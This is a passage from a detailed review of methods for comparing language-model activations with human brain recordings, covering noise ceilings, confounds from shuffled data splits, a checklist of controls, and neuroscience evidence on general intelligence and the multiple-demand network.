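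Huh and colleagues used a measure of this kind to show that artificial networks are becoming more like one another, while nearly all the recent brain evidence reviewed by López-Cardona and colleagues comes from regressions. The shared-representations view claims that networks converge both with each other and with brains, and these two claims have therefore been tested with different measures.

### When the measures disagree

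A made-up example shows how two measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. Suppose a brain region responds only to how concrete a word is. Model A has two units. One tracks concreteness perfectly, and the other tracks word length, which is unrelated to concreteness here and has a standard deviation three times as large. Model B has a single unit, which correlates with concreteness at 0.7.

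With plenty of data, the regression for model A gives the word-length unit no weight and scores 1.0, against 0.7 for model B. CKA includes the word-length unit in A's activity, so A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.49. Both rankings are correct, because model A contains everything the region represents but model B arranges words more like the region does.

Nearest-neighbour measures and CKA can also disagree, for instance about a model that groups synonyms correctly but scatters the groups at random.

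Disagreement may be less common in practice. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) say in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* that regressions and unfitted measures generally agree about which network designs and training objectives give better matches. They cite studies of visual cortex in monkeys and people, auditory cortex in people, and a brain region involved in navigation in rodents. This agreement is reassuring for comparisons between very different kinds of network, but less so for comparisons between two language models with similar scores. None of the studies they cite for it concerns reasoning.

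Researchers should therefore choose a measure that suits the theory they are testing. The shared-representations view is about how concepts are arranged, so RSA, CKA or a nearest-neighbour measure tests it more directly than a regression does. Ruthenis's view implies that language models lack something people use on unfamiliar problems. An encoding model tests this better because its regression can use any feature of the language model that helps predict brain activity. If it still can't predict activity in the relevant regions, the measure is unlikely to be the reason. The same flexibility makes a high score weaker evidence against his view.

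### The noise ceiling

A correlation of 0.30 could be close to the maximum for a noisy voxel but poor for a clean one. This maximum, called the noise ceiling, is the best score any model could reach on the data. Researchers estimate it by recording responses to the same stimulus more than once, since a model can predict only the part of the response that repeats.

Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give the formula for the simplest case, in which one person hears the same story n times under identical conditions:

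ceiling = √( S / (S + N/n) )

S is the variance of the repeatable signal, and N is the variance of the noise in a single hearing. If N is slightly less than four times S, the ceiling is 0.45 for a single hearing and 0.85 for an average of ten.

Suppose a model scores 0.30 in this voxel on a single hearing. The ceiling is 0.45, so the model reaches 67 per cent of the highest possible correlation (0.30 / 0.45 = 0.67). Explained variance is the square of the correlation, so the model explains 0.30² = 0.09 of the variance, while a perfect model would explain 0.45² = 0.2025. The model therefore captures 44 per cent of the variance that could be explained (0.09 / 0.2025 = 0.44). Both percentages are correct, but a reader who sees only "67 per cent of the ceiling" may mistake it for the share of the variance.

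Experienced researchers sometimes confuse correlation with explained variance. d'Ascoli and colleagues report a correlation of 0.54 after dividing by the noise ceiling, and describe it as 54 per cent of the explainable variance. The correct share is the square of the correlation, which is about 29 per cent.

A related mistake is to leave out a square root when estimating the ceiling itself. Researchers often split the repetitions into two halves, average each half and correlate the averages. Each half is noisier than the full average, so they adjust the correlation ρ upwards to 2ρ/(1 + ρ). The result is the largest share of the *variance* that a model could explain, and its square root is the ceiling for a correlation. According to *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?*, most published studies that use this method appear to omit the square root. In the voxel above, the ceiling would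 then be 0.20 instead of 0.45, and a model scoring 0.30 would seem to exceed it by half.

Estimating a ceiling is harder when each person hears the story only once and the repetitions come from different people. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) did this by correlating each person's activity in a voxel with the average activity of the other listeners. But a voxel at the same location in two people may respond to a different mixture of things. This method counts that difference as noise, even though an encoding model fitted to each person separately could predict it.

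Maier and colleagues derived how five common estimators of the ceiling behave and checked the results on simulated recordings, where they knew the true ceiling. A method that measures the noise directly, from how much repeated readings of the same moment differ, is accurate if the brain responds the same way to every repetition. Its remaining errors shrink as recordings get longer. When responses differ between people, all five estimators tend to give ceilings that are too low, which makes models look closer to perfect than they are. One widely used method predicts each person's activity from everyone else's and extrapolates to an infinite number of people. The researchers think its low estimates may explain why published scores often exceed the ceiling.

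Their real recordings came from people looking at pictures or watching a television episode, so nobody has yet shown how large the error is for spoken stories. But the mathematics doesn't depend on the kind of stimulus. When researchers have only a lower bound on the ceiling, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range from the raw score to the score divided by that bound. If 0.45 were a lower bound, the range for the model above would be 0.30 to 0.67.

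The cross-task test needs a ceiling too. Suppose a person's scans during algebra and journey planning correlate at 0.55. If two scans of the same person doing algebra correlate at only 0.60, and two scans of journey planning correlate no more strongly, the scans show almost no difference between the tasks. Without repeated scans of each task, neither Ruthenis nor Cannell could tell whether 0.55 was high.

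### Choices to fix before the scan

The 30-billion-parameter OPT model has 48 layers. A researcher who compared each layer with ten brain regions, using four measures of similarity, could calculate 1,920 scores and report whichever suited a favoured theory. For a fair test, researchers have to choose the layers, regions and measures in advance, along with the stimuli and the way of dividing the data.

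**Stimuli.** Natural stories engage the whole language system and make it practical to record for many hours. But many features of a story vary together, so it is hard to tell which of them produced a match. Testing the single-algorithm view also requires separating familiar from unfamiliar reasoning, which purpose-built problems can do but a podcast doesn't. Scores also depend on how closely the test material resembles the training material. The system built by d'Ascoli and colleagues learned mostly from the sitcom *Friends*. It scored 0.32 on a new season, an average of 0.21 on unfamiliar films and shows, and 0.17 on a silent Charlie Chaplin film.

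**Regions.** Averaging scores over the whole cortex prevents researchers from picking favourable regions, but a good match in language regions can then mask a poor one in planning regions. Cannell's remarks concern particular functions, so testing them requires specifying regions. An anatomical atlas defines the same regions for everyone without extra scanning. A functional localiser, which contrasts two conditions, takes extra scanning time, but it finds the region that serves a function in each individual, and that region's position varies from person to person.

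Comparing models at the same relative layer depth is simple, but it can favour one model family over another. Antonello and colleagues found the best match about three quarters of the way through the OPT models and much earlier in the LLaMA models. Choosing each model's best layer is fairer, provided the layer is chosen using different data from the data used for the final score. Combining all the layers avoids having to choose one, but it adds many more weights to estimate.

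**Train-test split.** Randomly chosen test moments cover the whole recording, but they can make the test too easy because neighbouring readings are so alike. Maier and colleagues recommend testing on continuous blocks, with unused gaps between them and the training data. Holding out entire stories is stricter and suits large datasets. With little data, researchers can divide a recording into several blocks and test on each in turn.

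The choice of measure follows from the theory, as above, but the plan should also state whether scores are correlations or explained variance and how the researchers will estimate the noise ceiling.

### Another person's brain as the standard

The noise ceiling is the score that a perfect model of one person's repeatable brain activity would get. Another person's brain would usually score lower, because people differ. Feather and colleagues therefore propose that a model should instead match a person's brain as well as another person's brain does. They also require the model to behave like a person, since a model could resemble one brain region and still behave nothing like a person.

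A researcher first chooses a measure of distance, M, and calculates two sets of results:

between people: M(person i, person j), for every pair of people

model to people: M(model, person i), for every person

The researcher then tests statistically whether the two sets differ. The model passes if the test detects no difference and its distances are not systematically larger than those between people.

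Noise lowers all these comparisons, so Feather and colleagues correct for it. With RSA, they split each person's repeated recordings into halves, 1 and 2, and calculate

corrected similarity of A and B = RSA(A₁, B₂) / √( RSA(A₁, A₂) × RSA(B₁, B₂) )

Suppose two people, A and B, score 0.24 with each other, and the two halves of each person's own data score 0.50 for A and 0.32 for B. Their corrected similarity is 0.24 / √(0.50 × 0.32) = 0.60. A model with a corrected score of 0.57 with B would be nearly as good a guide to B's brain as A is, even though its score is far below the ceiling of 1.

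Some models of vision come close to meeting this standard. Feather and colleagues report that these models reach about 90 per cent of the similarity between animals on a widely used set of recordings from a monkey brain region that recognises objects, and nearly as much in the visual cortex of mice. They suggest testing models on harder recordings. Models still fall short of the standard for hearing, language and physical understanding, and far short of it in a part of the monkey frontal cortex.

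A model can also pass because noisy or short recordings make people look less alike, which lowers the standard the model has to meet. Feather and colleagues reply that this is a fault of the datasets, and that researchers can check whether people look more alike as recordings grow. Small samples are also a problem. Three people, as in the podcast study, give only three distances between people and three between the model and a person. Even if all three of the model's distances were larger than those between people, a standard two-sided rank test would give a p-value of 0.10, above the usual 0.05 threshold. No model could fail this test, so the verdict would depend entirely on how the researcher judged "systematically larger".

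The standard is hardest to apply to unfamiliar problems, which are what Ruthenis and Cannell disagree about. One person may solve a logistics problem by picturing a map and another by making a list. Their frontal activity might then have little in common, so a model could match either person as well as they match each other without reasoning like a human. Feather and colleagues recommend measures that pick out what people's responses share. For unfamiliar problems, researchers would first have to show that those responses have enough in common to make the comparison worthwhile.

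## Checking what a high similarity score shows

A model can score close to the noise ceiling, or match a person's brain as well as another person's brain does, without processing language as people do. In the best-known example, *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Martin Schrimpf and colleagues scored 43 language models on three sets of brain recordings. Much later work on language models and brains builds on the paper.

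The best model, GPT2-XL, has about 1.5 billion parameters and accounted for all the explainable variance on one dataset. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to score higher, which the researchers took as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language. Even untrained models with random weights scored well. Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that the transformer, the standard design for language models, might itself make a network's computations more brain-like. If so, the result would support Cannell's claim that brains and modern networks have much the same components. But later reanalyses found simpler explanations for most of these results.

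### Shuffled data

The three datasets are small. In Pereira, the most studied of the three, nine people read 96 passages of four sentences each, and six people read 72 passages of three or four sentences. Each sentence has one fMRI reading. In the second dataset, five people with electrodes inside the skull read 52 sentences. In the third, five people listened to eight stories in a scanner.

Schrimpf and colleagues assigned readings to the training and test data at random. The second and fourth sentences of a passage could therefore be in the training data and the third in the test data. Neighbouring fMRI readings are alike partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so a regression could score well on the third sentence by predicting something close to the readings for the second and fourth.

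To measure how much this helps, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, built a baseline that contains no information about words. It gives each sentence a list of numbers, with one entry for every sentence in the dataset. For sentence i, entry j is proportional to

exp(−(i − j)² / 2σ²) if i and j are in the same passage, and 0 if they are not.

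The entries are largest for the sentence itself and its neighbours, and σ sets how fast they shrink with distance. The baseline contains only information about which sentences are close together, so it can't predict anything about a passage that is entirely missing from the training data.

With shuffled data, this baseline scored higher than GPT2-XL in both Pereira experiments. The researchers then checked whether the two were predicting the same part of the brain activity. They fitted regressions to each alone and to both together, and calculated

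share accounted for = 1 − (R²_both − R²_baseline) / R²_model

where R² is the proportion of variance in the test readings that a regression predicts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the language model predicts 10 per cent of the variance, the baseline 8 per cent and the two together 11 per cent. Adding the model gains only 3 points, so the baseline accounts for 70 per cent of what the model predicted. The real figures were 82 per cent in one experiment and 63 per cent in the other.

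The same team (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to more models in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. They found that the baseline accounted for over half of what GPT2-XL predicted in the electrode recordings and nearly all of it in the stories. Some of what the baseline accounted for may be a real response to language, since sentences in one passage usually share a topic, but the shuffled scores can't separate that response from the effect of closeness in time.

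Holding out whole passages also changed which layers of GPT2-XL scored highest on the Pereira data, from the early and late layers with shuffled data to the middle layers. In the 2024 analysis, the two sets of layer scores correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other, so a researcher who chose a layer using shuffled data would probably have picked one of the worst for held-out passages.

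Hadidi and colleagues also tested 36 of the original models for a link between next-word prediction and brain scores. When they held out whole passages and excluded the simplest models, which give each word a fixed vector, they found no significant link in any of the three datasets.

Models like GPT2, which see only the preceding words, did not consistently beat models that also see the following words. Part of their apparent advantage came from how researchers reduce a sentence to one vector. Many use the vector of the last token, which in the Pereira dataset is always a full stop. With that method, GPT-like transformers scored significantly higher than transformers that also see the following words in 51 per cent of pairings. When the team averaged or summed the vectors of all the tokens, the figure fell below 10 per cent.

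### Length, position and word meaning

Untrained GPT2-XL still predicted some brain activity even with whole passages held out. Feghhi and colleagues suspected that two simple features explained this, the number of words in a sentence and the sentence's position in its passage. Together, these accounted for 98 per cent of what the untrained model predicted in one Pereira experiment and all of it in the other.

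An untrained model encodes both sentence position and sentence length by accident. It adds a fixed random vector to each token based on its position, so sentences at the same point in different passages end up with similar vectors. Its first layer also turns inputs that average zero into outputs that average slightly more than zero, and when a researcher adds up the vectors for a sentence, this surplus grows with every word. The volunteers had four seconds to read each sentence, so their brains presumably did more work on longer ones. A match between an untrained model and brain data therefore needn't mean that transformers are brain-like.

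For the trained model, the team added *static word embeddings*, which give each word one vector regardless of the sentence it appears in. In the first experiment, length, position and word embeddings together predicted 2.5 per cent of the variance, compared with 3.2 per cent for GPT2-XL. In the second, they predicted 4.0 per cent, slightly more than GPT2-XL's 3.7 per cent. When the researchers chose the best combination of features for each voxel, the simple features accounted for 81 per cent of what GPT2-XL predicted in the first experiment and 90 per cent in the second. Adding features for word senses (such as "mouse" the animal and "mouse" the device) and sentence structure raised these figures to 90 and 98 per cent.

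In the electrode recordings, a word's position in its sentence accounted for about 82 per cent of what trained GPT2-XL predicted. In the stories, the 2024 analysis found no brain region whose activity GPT2-XL predicted significantly better than chance after correcting for the number of regions tested. Hadidi and colleagues repeated their main comparison with three other language models, including one from the Llama family, and again found that simple features explained most of the match.

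Word position may partly be a proxy for a real language process. In the electrode recordings, activity at many sites rises from word to word, and earlier research linked this rise to building up the meaning of the sentence. A feature that counts words would predict the same rise. Hadidi and colleagues say it is unclear whether the match reflects this process or only word position. They also acknowledge that noise and small samples may put large models, with their many regression weights, at a disadvantage. So language models may capture more than these analyses found, but the original scores are not good evidence that they do.

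### How far the criticism applies

Samuel Nastase, a neuroscientist who has worked on many encoding studies, reviewed a 2025 preprint of the follow-up on his web page, *Open reviews* (2025). He thought the criticism of shuffled data was "unequivocally correct", but feared that readers would apply it to the whole field. He checked a number of papers from other groups and found that they had tested on continuous blocks of data, separate scanner runs or new stories. Hadidi and colleagues similarly found that only one of 28 language studies using other datasets had shuffled its data. However, only one of the eight studies they identified as using shuffled splits clearly said so.

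Nastase also questioned the choice of voxels. Schrimpf and colleagues used a functional localiser that contrasts real sentences with strings of nonwords. This localiser tends to select voxels that respond strongly to every sentence, but an encoding model needs voxels whose response varies from one sentence to another. The selected voxels might therefore be unusually easy to predict from position and length. Hadidi and colleagues list this possibility among their study's limitations.

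Finding no link with next-word prediction in three small datasets doesn't rule one out elsewhere. Nastase pointed to research by Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King, who found such a link in data from about 100 people scanned with fMRI and 95 with MEG. Hadidi and colleagues describe the wider evidence as mixed but leaning positive.

Antonello and colleagues avoided the shuffling problem in their podcast study by testing on separate stories. They also noticed a signal that depended on position during the first 100 seconds of each story, and removed those readings from the test data.

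In *How Large Language Models Align with the Brain*, Fodor and Suzuki reanalysed six fMRI datasets with 74 participants. They used the same procedure throughout and calculated both encoding scores and representational similarity. The models correlated with brain activity in all six datasets. Transformers usually did better than simple word embeddings, but the difference was modest and unrelated to model size. Fodor and Suzuki suggest that choices of method may explain some of the differences others reported between models. The match with brain activity therefore seems robust, but the advantage of a full language model over word embeddings is less certain.

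### What the replies establish

Parra (2025) answered several other objections in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*. One was that the match came from comparing very long lists of numbers, which can produce high correlations by chance. Parra compressed each brain response from about 200,000 numbers to 50, and the main results remained. Parra also used two similarity measures that don't involve regression, and found that deeper layers of the best-scoring language model were more similar to the brain.

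To test whether any network trained to fill in missing items would match the brain, Parra used three models trained on protein sequences instead of text. None scored above 0.03, while the weakest text-trained model in the comparison scored 0.23, so learning from language evidently matters.

But this doesn't answer the main criticisms by Feghhi and colleagues. Parra divided the data into five parts and tested on each in turn, but he doesn't state whether he kept sentences from the same passage together. If he split passages across parts, the protein models would be a poor control. A text-trained model can give similar vectors to sentences about the same topic. These sentences often come from the same passage, so the model's score can benefit from the similarity of neighbouring brain readings. A protein model's vectors don't reflect topic, so its score would not benefit in the same way.

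Parra also used one of the two Pereira experiments, without controlling for sentence length or position. In that experiment, Feghhi and colleagues had found that length and position alone predicted 3.1 per cent of the variance in language voxels, compared with 3.7 per cent for GPT2-XL. When Parra removed the models' information about word position, some scores fell by as much as 0.4. He attributes this to the loss of sentence structure. The scores would also fall if position itself accounted for much of the match, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

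*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* reports a more direct test, in which language models were deliberately trained to predict brain activity poorly while still predicting text well. These models did worse than matched models on over 200 language tasks. This makes it unlikely that the match between models and brain activity depends entirely on incidental features such as sentence length, because losing those should do little harm to a model's grasp of language. The test doesn't show which useful features the models lost, or whether brains compute those features in the same way.

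### Testing whether scores can identify a mechanism

Nobody fully knows how the brain processes language, so researchers can't check whether the model with the highest score is the one that works most like the brain. In 2023, Yena Han, Tomaso Poggio and Brian Cheung avoided this problem by replacing the brain with an artificial network whose design they knew. They treated the network's responses to images as brain recordings, scored candidate networks against them, and checked whether the scores identified the right design. They tested two ways of scoring similarity, linear encoding models and centred kernel alignment.

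Whether a score identified the right network depended on factors unrelated to the network's design, such as which images the researchers used. The scores also had limited success in identifying broad features of the design. This is a warning for brain research, because Han and colleagues could record their target network far more completely than anyone can record a brain. The test covered only vision, so it doesn't show how often scores for language or reasoning would fail.

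*Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* describes a case in which the models that best predicted a real neural circuit's activity disagreed with the circuit's known properties. Researchers who relied on the scores alone would have preferred the wrong models.

A version of Han and colleagues' test would suit the dispute between Ruthenis and Cannell. Researchers could build one network that works out new methods for unfamiliar problems and another that chooses among memorised methods, then use each in place of the brain. If the proposed measure could not distinguish the two networks even with perfect recordings of their activity, it would be unlikely to settle the dispute with fMRI.

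### Prediction or useful features

The link between next-word prediction and brain scores has another possible explanation, even where it holds. In *Predictive coding or just feature discovery?* (2024), Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth found the link in data from people who each listened to about five hours of stories, but argued that it doesn't show that the brain is predicting words.

Antonello and Huth argue that a model that learns to predict text has to pick up many features of language, including grammar, topic and word meaning. Those features help with many tasks besides prediction, and a brain that understands speech probably represents many of them for its own purposes. Antonello and Huth found that next-word prediction ability was neither the only nor the best explanation for why some representations matched the brain better than others. Within a language model, the representations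 that were best at predicting the next word matched the brain less well than some others did. If the brain and the model matched because both were predicting words, the most predictive representations should have matched best.

This account fits the shared-representations view well, since it explains the match by what capable systems learn about the same material. It is also compatible with Ruthenis's view, on which language models can have plenty of stored knowledge. To choose between the two views, we need to know which features produce the match, and a single score doesn't show this. *Back to the Feature* therefore proposes examining the individual dimensions of a model's vectors that contribute to the match.

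### Shared computation or shared word meaning

In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (May 2026), Yang, He and colleagues tested whether the match comes from computations that brains and models share or mainly from the meanings of words. They used fMRI recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French, and tested each regression on a scanner run of about ten minutes that was not used to fit it, partly to avoid the problem found by Feghhi and colleagues.

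Their main language model was a multilingual version of BERT, an older model that uses the words on both sides of each word. It predicted activity in many of the same regions in all three languages. But the average scores were low, only about 0.04 even in the best-predicted of the large brain networks.

If a model's layers correspond to stages of processing in the brain, early layers should best match regions that process sound, and later layers should best match regions that combine meaning over longer stretches. Yang and colleagues found no consistent progression like this. Most pairs of layers had similar scores in most regions, even though the model's activity changed substantially from layer to layer. GPT-2 showed much the same pattern. Mistral, a larger model, had bigger differences between layers, but no simple progression either.

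The researchers also compared BERT with FastText, a set of static word embeddings, which scored slightly higher on average in all three languages. BERT's processing of context did add some predictive power. In 46 of 416 regions in English, its last layer predicted variance that its input vectors could not, while the input vectors added nothing beyond the last layer in any region.

Finally, the team looked at two measures that researchers have proposed to explain why some layers match the brain better. One was *surprisal*, which is high when a model gives the actual word a low probability, and the other was the number of independent dimensions in each layer's activity. Neither followed the rise and fall in brain scores across layers. Yang and colleagues conclude that the match reflects stable information, such as word meaning, more than a shared sequence of computations.

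The evidence against a simple correspondence between layers and brain regions is stronger than the evidence that context matters little. BERT received only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, whereas Antonello and colleagues gave their models up to 512 tokens. Yang and colleagues also note that the story has simple grammar and a mostly linear plot, so word meanings may explain more of the brain activity than usual. Their highest scores came from the primary auditory cortex, which processes sound. A text model receives no sound, so the timing of the words may account for part of the match there.

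Researchers can separate word meaning from sentence structure more directly by keeping the words similar and changing how they fit together. "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "the pilot thanked the nurse" contain the same words but describe different events. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, scanned people reading such sentences and compared the brain responses with several models. When sentences had similar words but different structures, the language models diverged from the brain responses, while models that explicitly included sentence structure could capture meaning beyond the individual words. The journal's editors called the evidence solid but noted that the sentences were highly controlled. People may rely more on structure when reading sentences like these than when following a story.

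### The logical gap

Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin addressed the reasoning behind these studies in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023). They set out arguments from the research literature in formal logic and found a common mistake, which in its simplest form is:

1. If a model works as the brain does, its activity will predict brain activity.
2. Its activity predicts brain activity.
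3. Therefore, it works as the brain does.

A high similarity score doesn't show that a model works like the brain, because models that work differently may also predict brain activity. A printed tide table predicts the height of the sea accurately, but it contains nothing that moves water. A model that does work like the brain won't necessarily score highly either, since that prediction depends on assumptions about how the mechanism affects the recordings.

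A high score can still be evidence that a model and the brain use similar mechanisms, provided such a score is more likely when they do. In an invented example, a model has a 90 per cent chance of a high score if it shares the brain's mechanism, and a 75 per cent chance if it represents words similarly but uses a different mechanism. A high score would then favour a shared mechanism by only 1.2 to 1, while a low score would count against it by 2.5 to 1.

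Controls make a positive result more informative. If researchers test whether the model improves on predictions from length, position and word meaning, the chance of success might fall to 60 per cent for a model with the shared mechanism and 15 per cent for one without it. Success would then favour a shared mechanism by 4 to 1.

### A checklist of controls

Failing a control means that the score has another explanation, or that the measure can't be used to answer the question. It doesn't prove that the brain and the model work differently. Studies that compare models of different sizes also need to control for the number of features in each model.

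The cross-task test needs some of the same precautions. If a volunteer does algebra and journey planning a minute apart in one scanner run, the scans may look alike because they are close in time. Researchers should compare scans from separate runs and vary the order of the tasks. They should also match the tasks for difficulty, or check how much of the similarity is due to difficulty.

| Control | What the researcher does | What failure looks like |
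|---|---|---|
| Separate test material | Holds out whole passages, runs or stories | The score collapses, or the best layers and models change, compared with shuffled data |
| Closeness in time | Scores a baseline that records only which readings are neighbours | The baseline does about as well as the language model |
| Length, position and word rate | Fits these features first, then adds the model | Adding the model barely improves the prediction |
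| Word meaning | Adds static word embeddings to the simple features | The language model adds little beyond the embeddings |
| Training | Scores the same model with random weights | The untrained model scores nearly as high as the trained one |
| Training material | Scores a similar model trained on something other than language | The other model matches the brain equally well |
| Sentence structure | Uses similar words in different arrangements | The model treats sentences as alike when the brain does not |
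| Extraction method | Compares last-token, averaged and summed vectors | A different kind of model wins under each method |
| Other data and regions | Repeats the analysis with new people, material and voxels | The result appears in only one dataset or set of voxels |
| Explanation for the score | Tests whether other abilities explain it as well as the proposed one | General usefulness explains the scores as well as next-word prediction does |
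| Known answer | Replaces the brain with a network of known design | The highest score goes to a network with the wrong design |

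## What studies of human brains show about general intelligence

By the time of the 2023 exchange, neuroscientists had spent more than two decades comparing brain scans of people doing different demanding tasks. Much of this work tried to explain an older finding about test scores, which Ruthenis also relies on when he says that one variable accounts for much of a person's competence in every field.

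### The g factor

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. Psychologists summarise this pattern with *g*, the general factor, a single score calculated from a person's results on a varied set of tests. Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues (2026) write in *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* that *g* accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in test performance, and that people's ranking on *g* stays much the same whichever tests a psychologist uses.

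The simplest model treats a person's score on test i as

score_i = λ_i × g + s_i

where λ_i, the test's loading, measures how strongly the test depends on g, and s_i is everything specific to that test. If all scores have the same spread and the specific parts are unrelated, tests i and j correlate at λ_i × λ_j. In the three groups of people that Buchanan and colleagues studied, loadings ran from 0.28 to 0.73. Two tests at those extremes would correlate at only about 0.20.

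Test scores can correlate in this way without a single underlying mechanism, even though the equation above makes g look like one. Suppose there are 25 unrelated skills, all equally useful, and each test draws on 10 of them at random. Two tests then share four skills on average, so their scores correlate at about 0.40. Fitting the equation to these scores would give a loading of about 0.63 for every test and a g that accounts for 40 per cent of the variation, although nobody in the example has any general ability. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this point early in the twentieth century.

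Skills may also strengthen one another, as reading builds vocabulary and vocabulary makes reading easier. *Mitochondrial Functioning ≠ General Intelligence* describes a 2006 model by Han van der Maas and colleagues in which g emerges from this mutual reinforcement, and a later model in which g emerges as a growing child connects facts and procedures. The paper replies to David Geary, who had attributed g to the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy.

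As Geary's proposal illustrates, g describes differences *between people*. Every healthy adult should have the algorithm Ruthenis proposes. If everyone's copy were equally good, it would produce no differences in test scores, and g would have to come from something else, such as energy supply or general health. Ruthenis can explain g by adding that some copies are better than others or run on better hardware. Cannell can explain it by overlapping skills, or by a learning process that works better in some people than in others.

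### The multiple-demand network

According to *Binet's Error*, researchers had long regarded the frontal lobes as the seat of human intelligence, yet patients with frontal damage often kept a normal IQ. John Duncan, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, argued that this was because IQ tests measure both crystallized and fluid intelligence, and the frontal lobes matter mainly for the fluid kind. In his view, people use the frontal lobes to set goals, keep them in mind and check progress. Patients with major frontal damage may fully understand a rule and still fail to act on it, which is known as goal neglect.

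In 2000, Duncan and colleagues tested the idea with positron emission tomography, which uses a radioactive tracer to follow blood flow. They compared tasks that correlate strongly with g with matched tasks that correlate weakly, using spatial, verbal and perceptual-motor material. The tasks that correlate strongly with g produced extra activity mainly in the lateral frontal cortex, in similar places for all three kinds of material. On Thomson's account, they should have engaged a wide sample of the brain's functions.

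Averaging over people can create false overlap, because one person's arithmetic region may be in the same place as another person's spatial memory region. Evelina Fedorenko, Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher therefore analysed each person separately in 2013. They used seven pairs of hard and easy tasks, including arithmetic, holding items in memory and ignoring misleading information. Within each person, the same voxels responded to difficulty across the tasks, and these voxels were often right beside highly specialised regions.

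Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020), in *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, drew a sharper map from scans of 449 young adults in the Human Connectome Project, a large American imaging study. They used three contrasts:

- In the memory task, people saw a series of pictures and judged whether each matched the one two places earlier. In the easy version they looked out for one fixed picture.
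- In the reasoning task, people worked out whether two shapes differed in form or texture, then decided whether a second pair differed in the same way. In the easy version a word on the screen told them which feature to compare.
- In the arithmetic task, people heard sums and chose between two answers. For comparison they listened to short versions of Aesop's fables and answered a question about each.

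The researchers divided each person's cortex into 180 regions per hemisphere, using that person's own anatomy and activity. Averaged over the two hemispheres, 27 of the 180 regions were more active in the harder or arithmetic condition of each of the three contrasts. Ten of these, the "core", responded most strongly, and their activity rose and fell together while people rested. When the team split the volunteers into two groups, 24 of the 27 regions reappeared in one group and 25 in the other.

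These results are close to what the single-algorithm view should predict, which is that very different kinds of mental work use a common set of regions. *Task-induced brain activity in aphasic stroke patients* describes the network as barely engaged by overlearned tasks and active when people face new problems, as Ruthenis would expect.

But the hard tasks in these studies were not unfamiliar in his sense. Every volunteer already knew how to add. Assem and colleagues found that even the easy memory and reasoning tasks activated nine of the ten core regions more than staring at a cross did, although some of that activity may reflect seeing pictures and pressing buttons. The network seems to respond to effort at least as much as to novelty.

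On the learned-circuits view, the network's activity could instead reflect the controller that Cannell places in the basal ganglia. This fits well with Assem and colleagues' finding that, outside the cortex, multiple-demand activity was strongest in the cerebellum and in the caudate, a part of the basal ganglia.

Evidence from monkeys complicates the single-algorithm account. *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque* compares the human network with its counterpart in macaques. In the likely counterpart regions, single neurons adapt their responses to the animal's current task. Shah's reading of Yudkowsky requires that having the network is what separates people from chimpanzees, which cannot be true if macaques also have a version of it. A macaque version is compatible with Cotra's reading, which puts the important innovation much further back in evolution, and with Cannell's view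 that the human version is mainly larger and better taught.

### What happens when the network is damaged

A scan can show that a region is active during reasoning, but the person might reason just as well without it. Studies of patients with brain damage test whether the region is necessary.

In 2010, Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues studied 80 patients with damage to limited areas of cortex. They estimated how much fluid intelligence each patient had lost and related the loss to the location of the damage. Only damage to the frontal and parietal regions that respond in fluid-intelligence tests predicted a loss. A 2018 follow-up separated the multiple-demand network from nearby language regions, using brain scans of healthy people to estimate how much of each patient's damage fell in each system. Damage to the multiple-demand network predicted lower fluid intelligence, while damage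 to the language system predicted worse verbal fluency.

A larger study had partly conflicting results. In *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022) tested 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain and 165 healthy people. Everyone attempted 12 problems from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, each a grid of geometric figures with a piece missing.

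| Group | Average score out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Healthy people | 8.67 |
| Left frontal damage | 7.71 |
| Right frontal damage | 6.49 |
| Left damage outside the frontal lobe | 8.00 |
| Right damage outside the frontal lobe | 8.14 |

Only the groups with frontal damage scored significantly below healthy people, and right frontal damage did more harm than left. Neither the presence nor the extent of damage in the multiple-demand network made a significant difference. Cipolotti and colleagues conclude that fluid intelligence depends on a set of mainly right frontal regions rather than a more widely distributed network.

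Their evidence against the network is weaker than their evidence for the right frontal lobe. Only 23 of the 176 patients with brain images had no damage in the network, so the comparison had little chance of detecting a modest effect. They also measured extent as the share of a patient's damage that fell inside the network. A small lesion wholly inside the network therefore scores 100 per cent, while a lesion ten times larger but half inside scores 50 per cent, even though it destroys five times as much of the network. When the team analysed the parts of the network separately, damage to one right frontal part did predict lower scores.

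In a smaller study that bears more directly on the dispute, the same group gave patients both Raven's matrices and a verbal reasoning test. Only right frontal damage significantly lowered scores on the matrices, and only left frontal damage significantly lowered scores on the verbal test. This is easier to explain with separate circuits for visual and verbal reasoning than with a single reasoning component, since damage to a single component should lower both scores. But small samples could also explain why each effect was significant on only one side, and in the larger study left frontal damage lowered scores on the matrices too.

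Even a perfectly consistent result would fit both views. Ruthenis could say that patients had lost part of the general algorithm, while Cannell could say that they had lost the ability to keep a goal in mind, which every learned routine needs in order to finish. Damage to something that every routine depends on would impair all of them, even if the damaged part was not itself a general algorithm.

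### Language and reasoning

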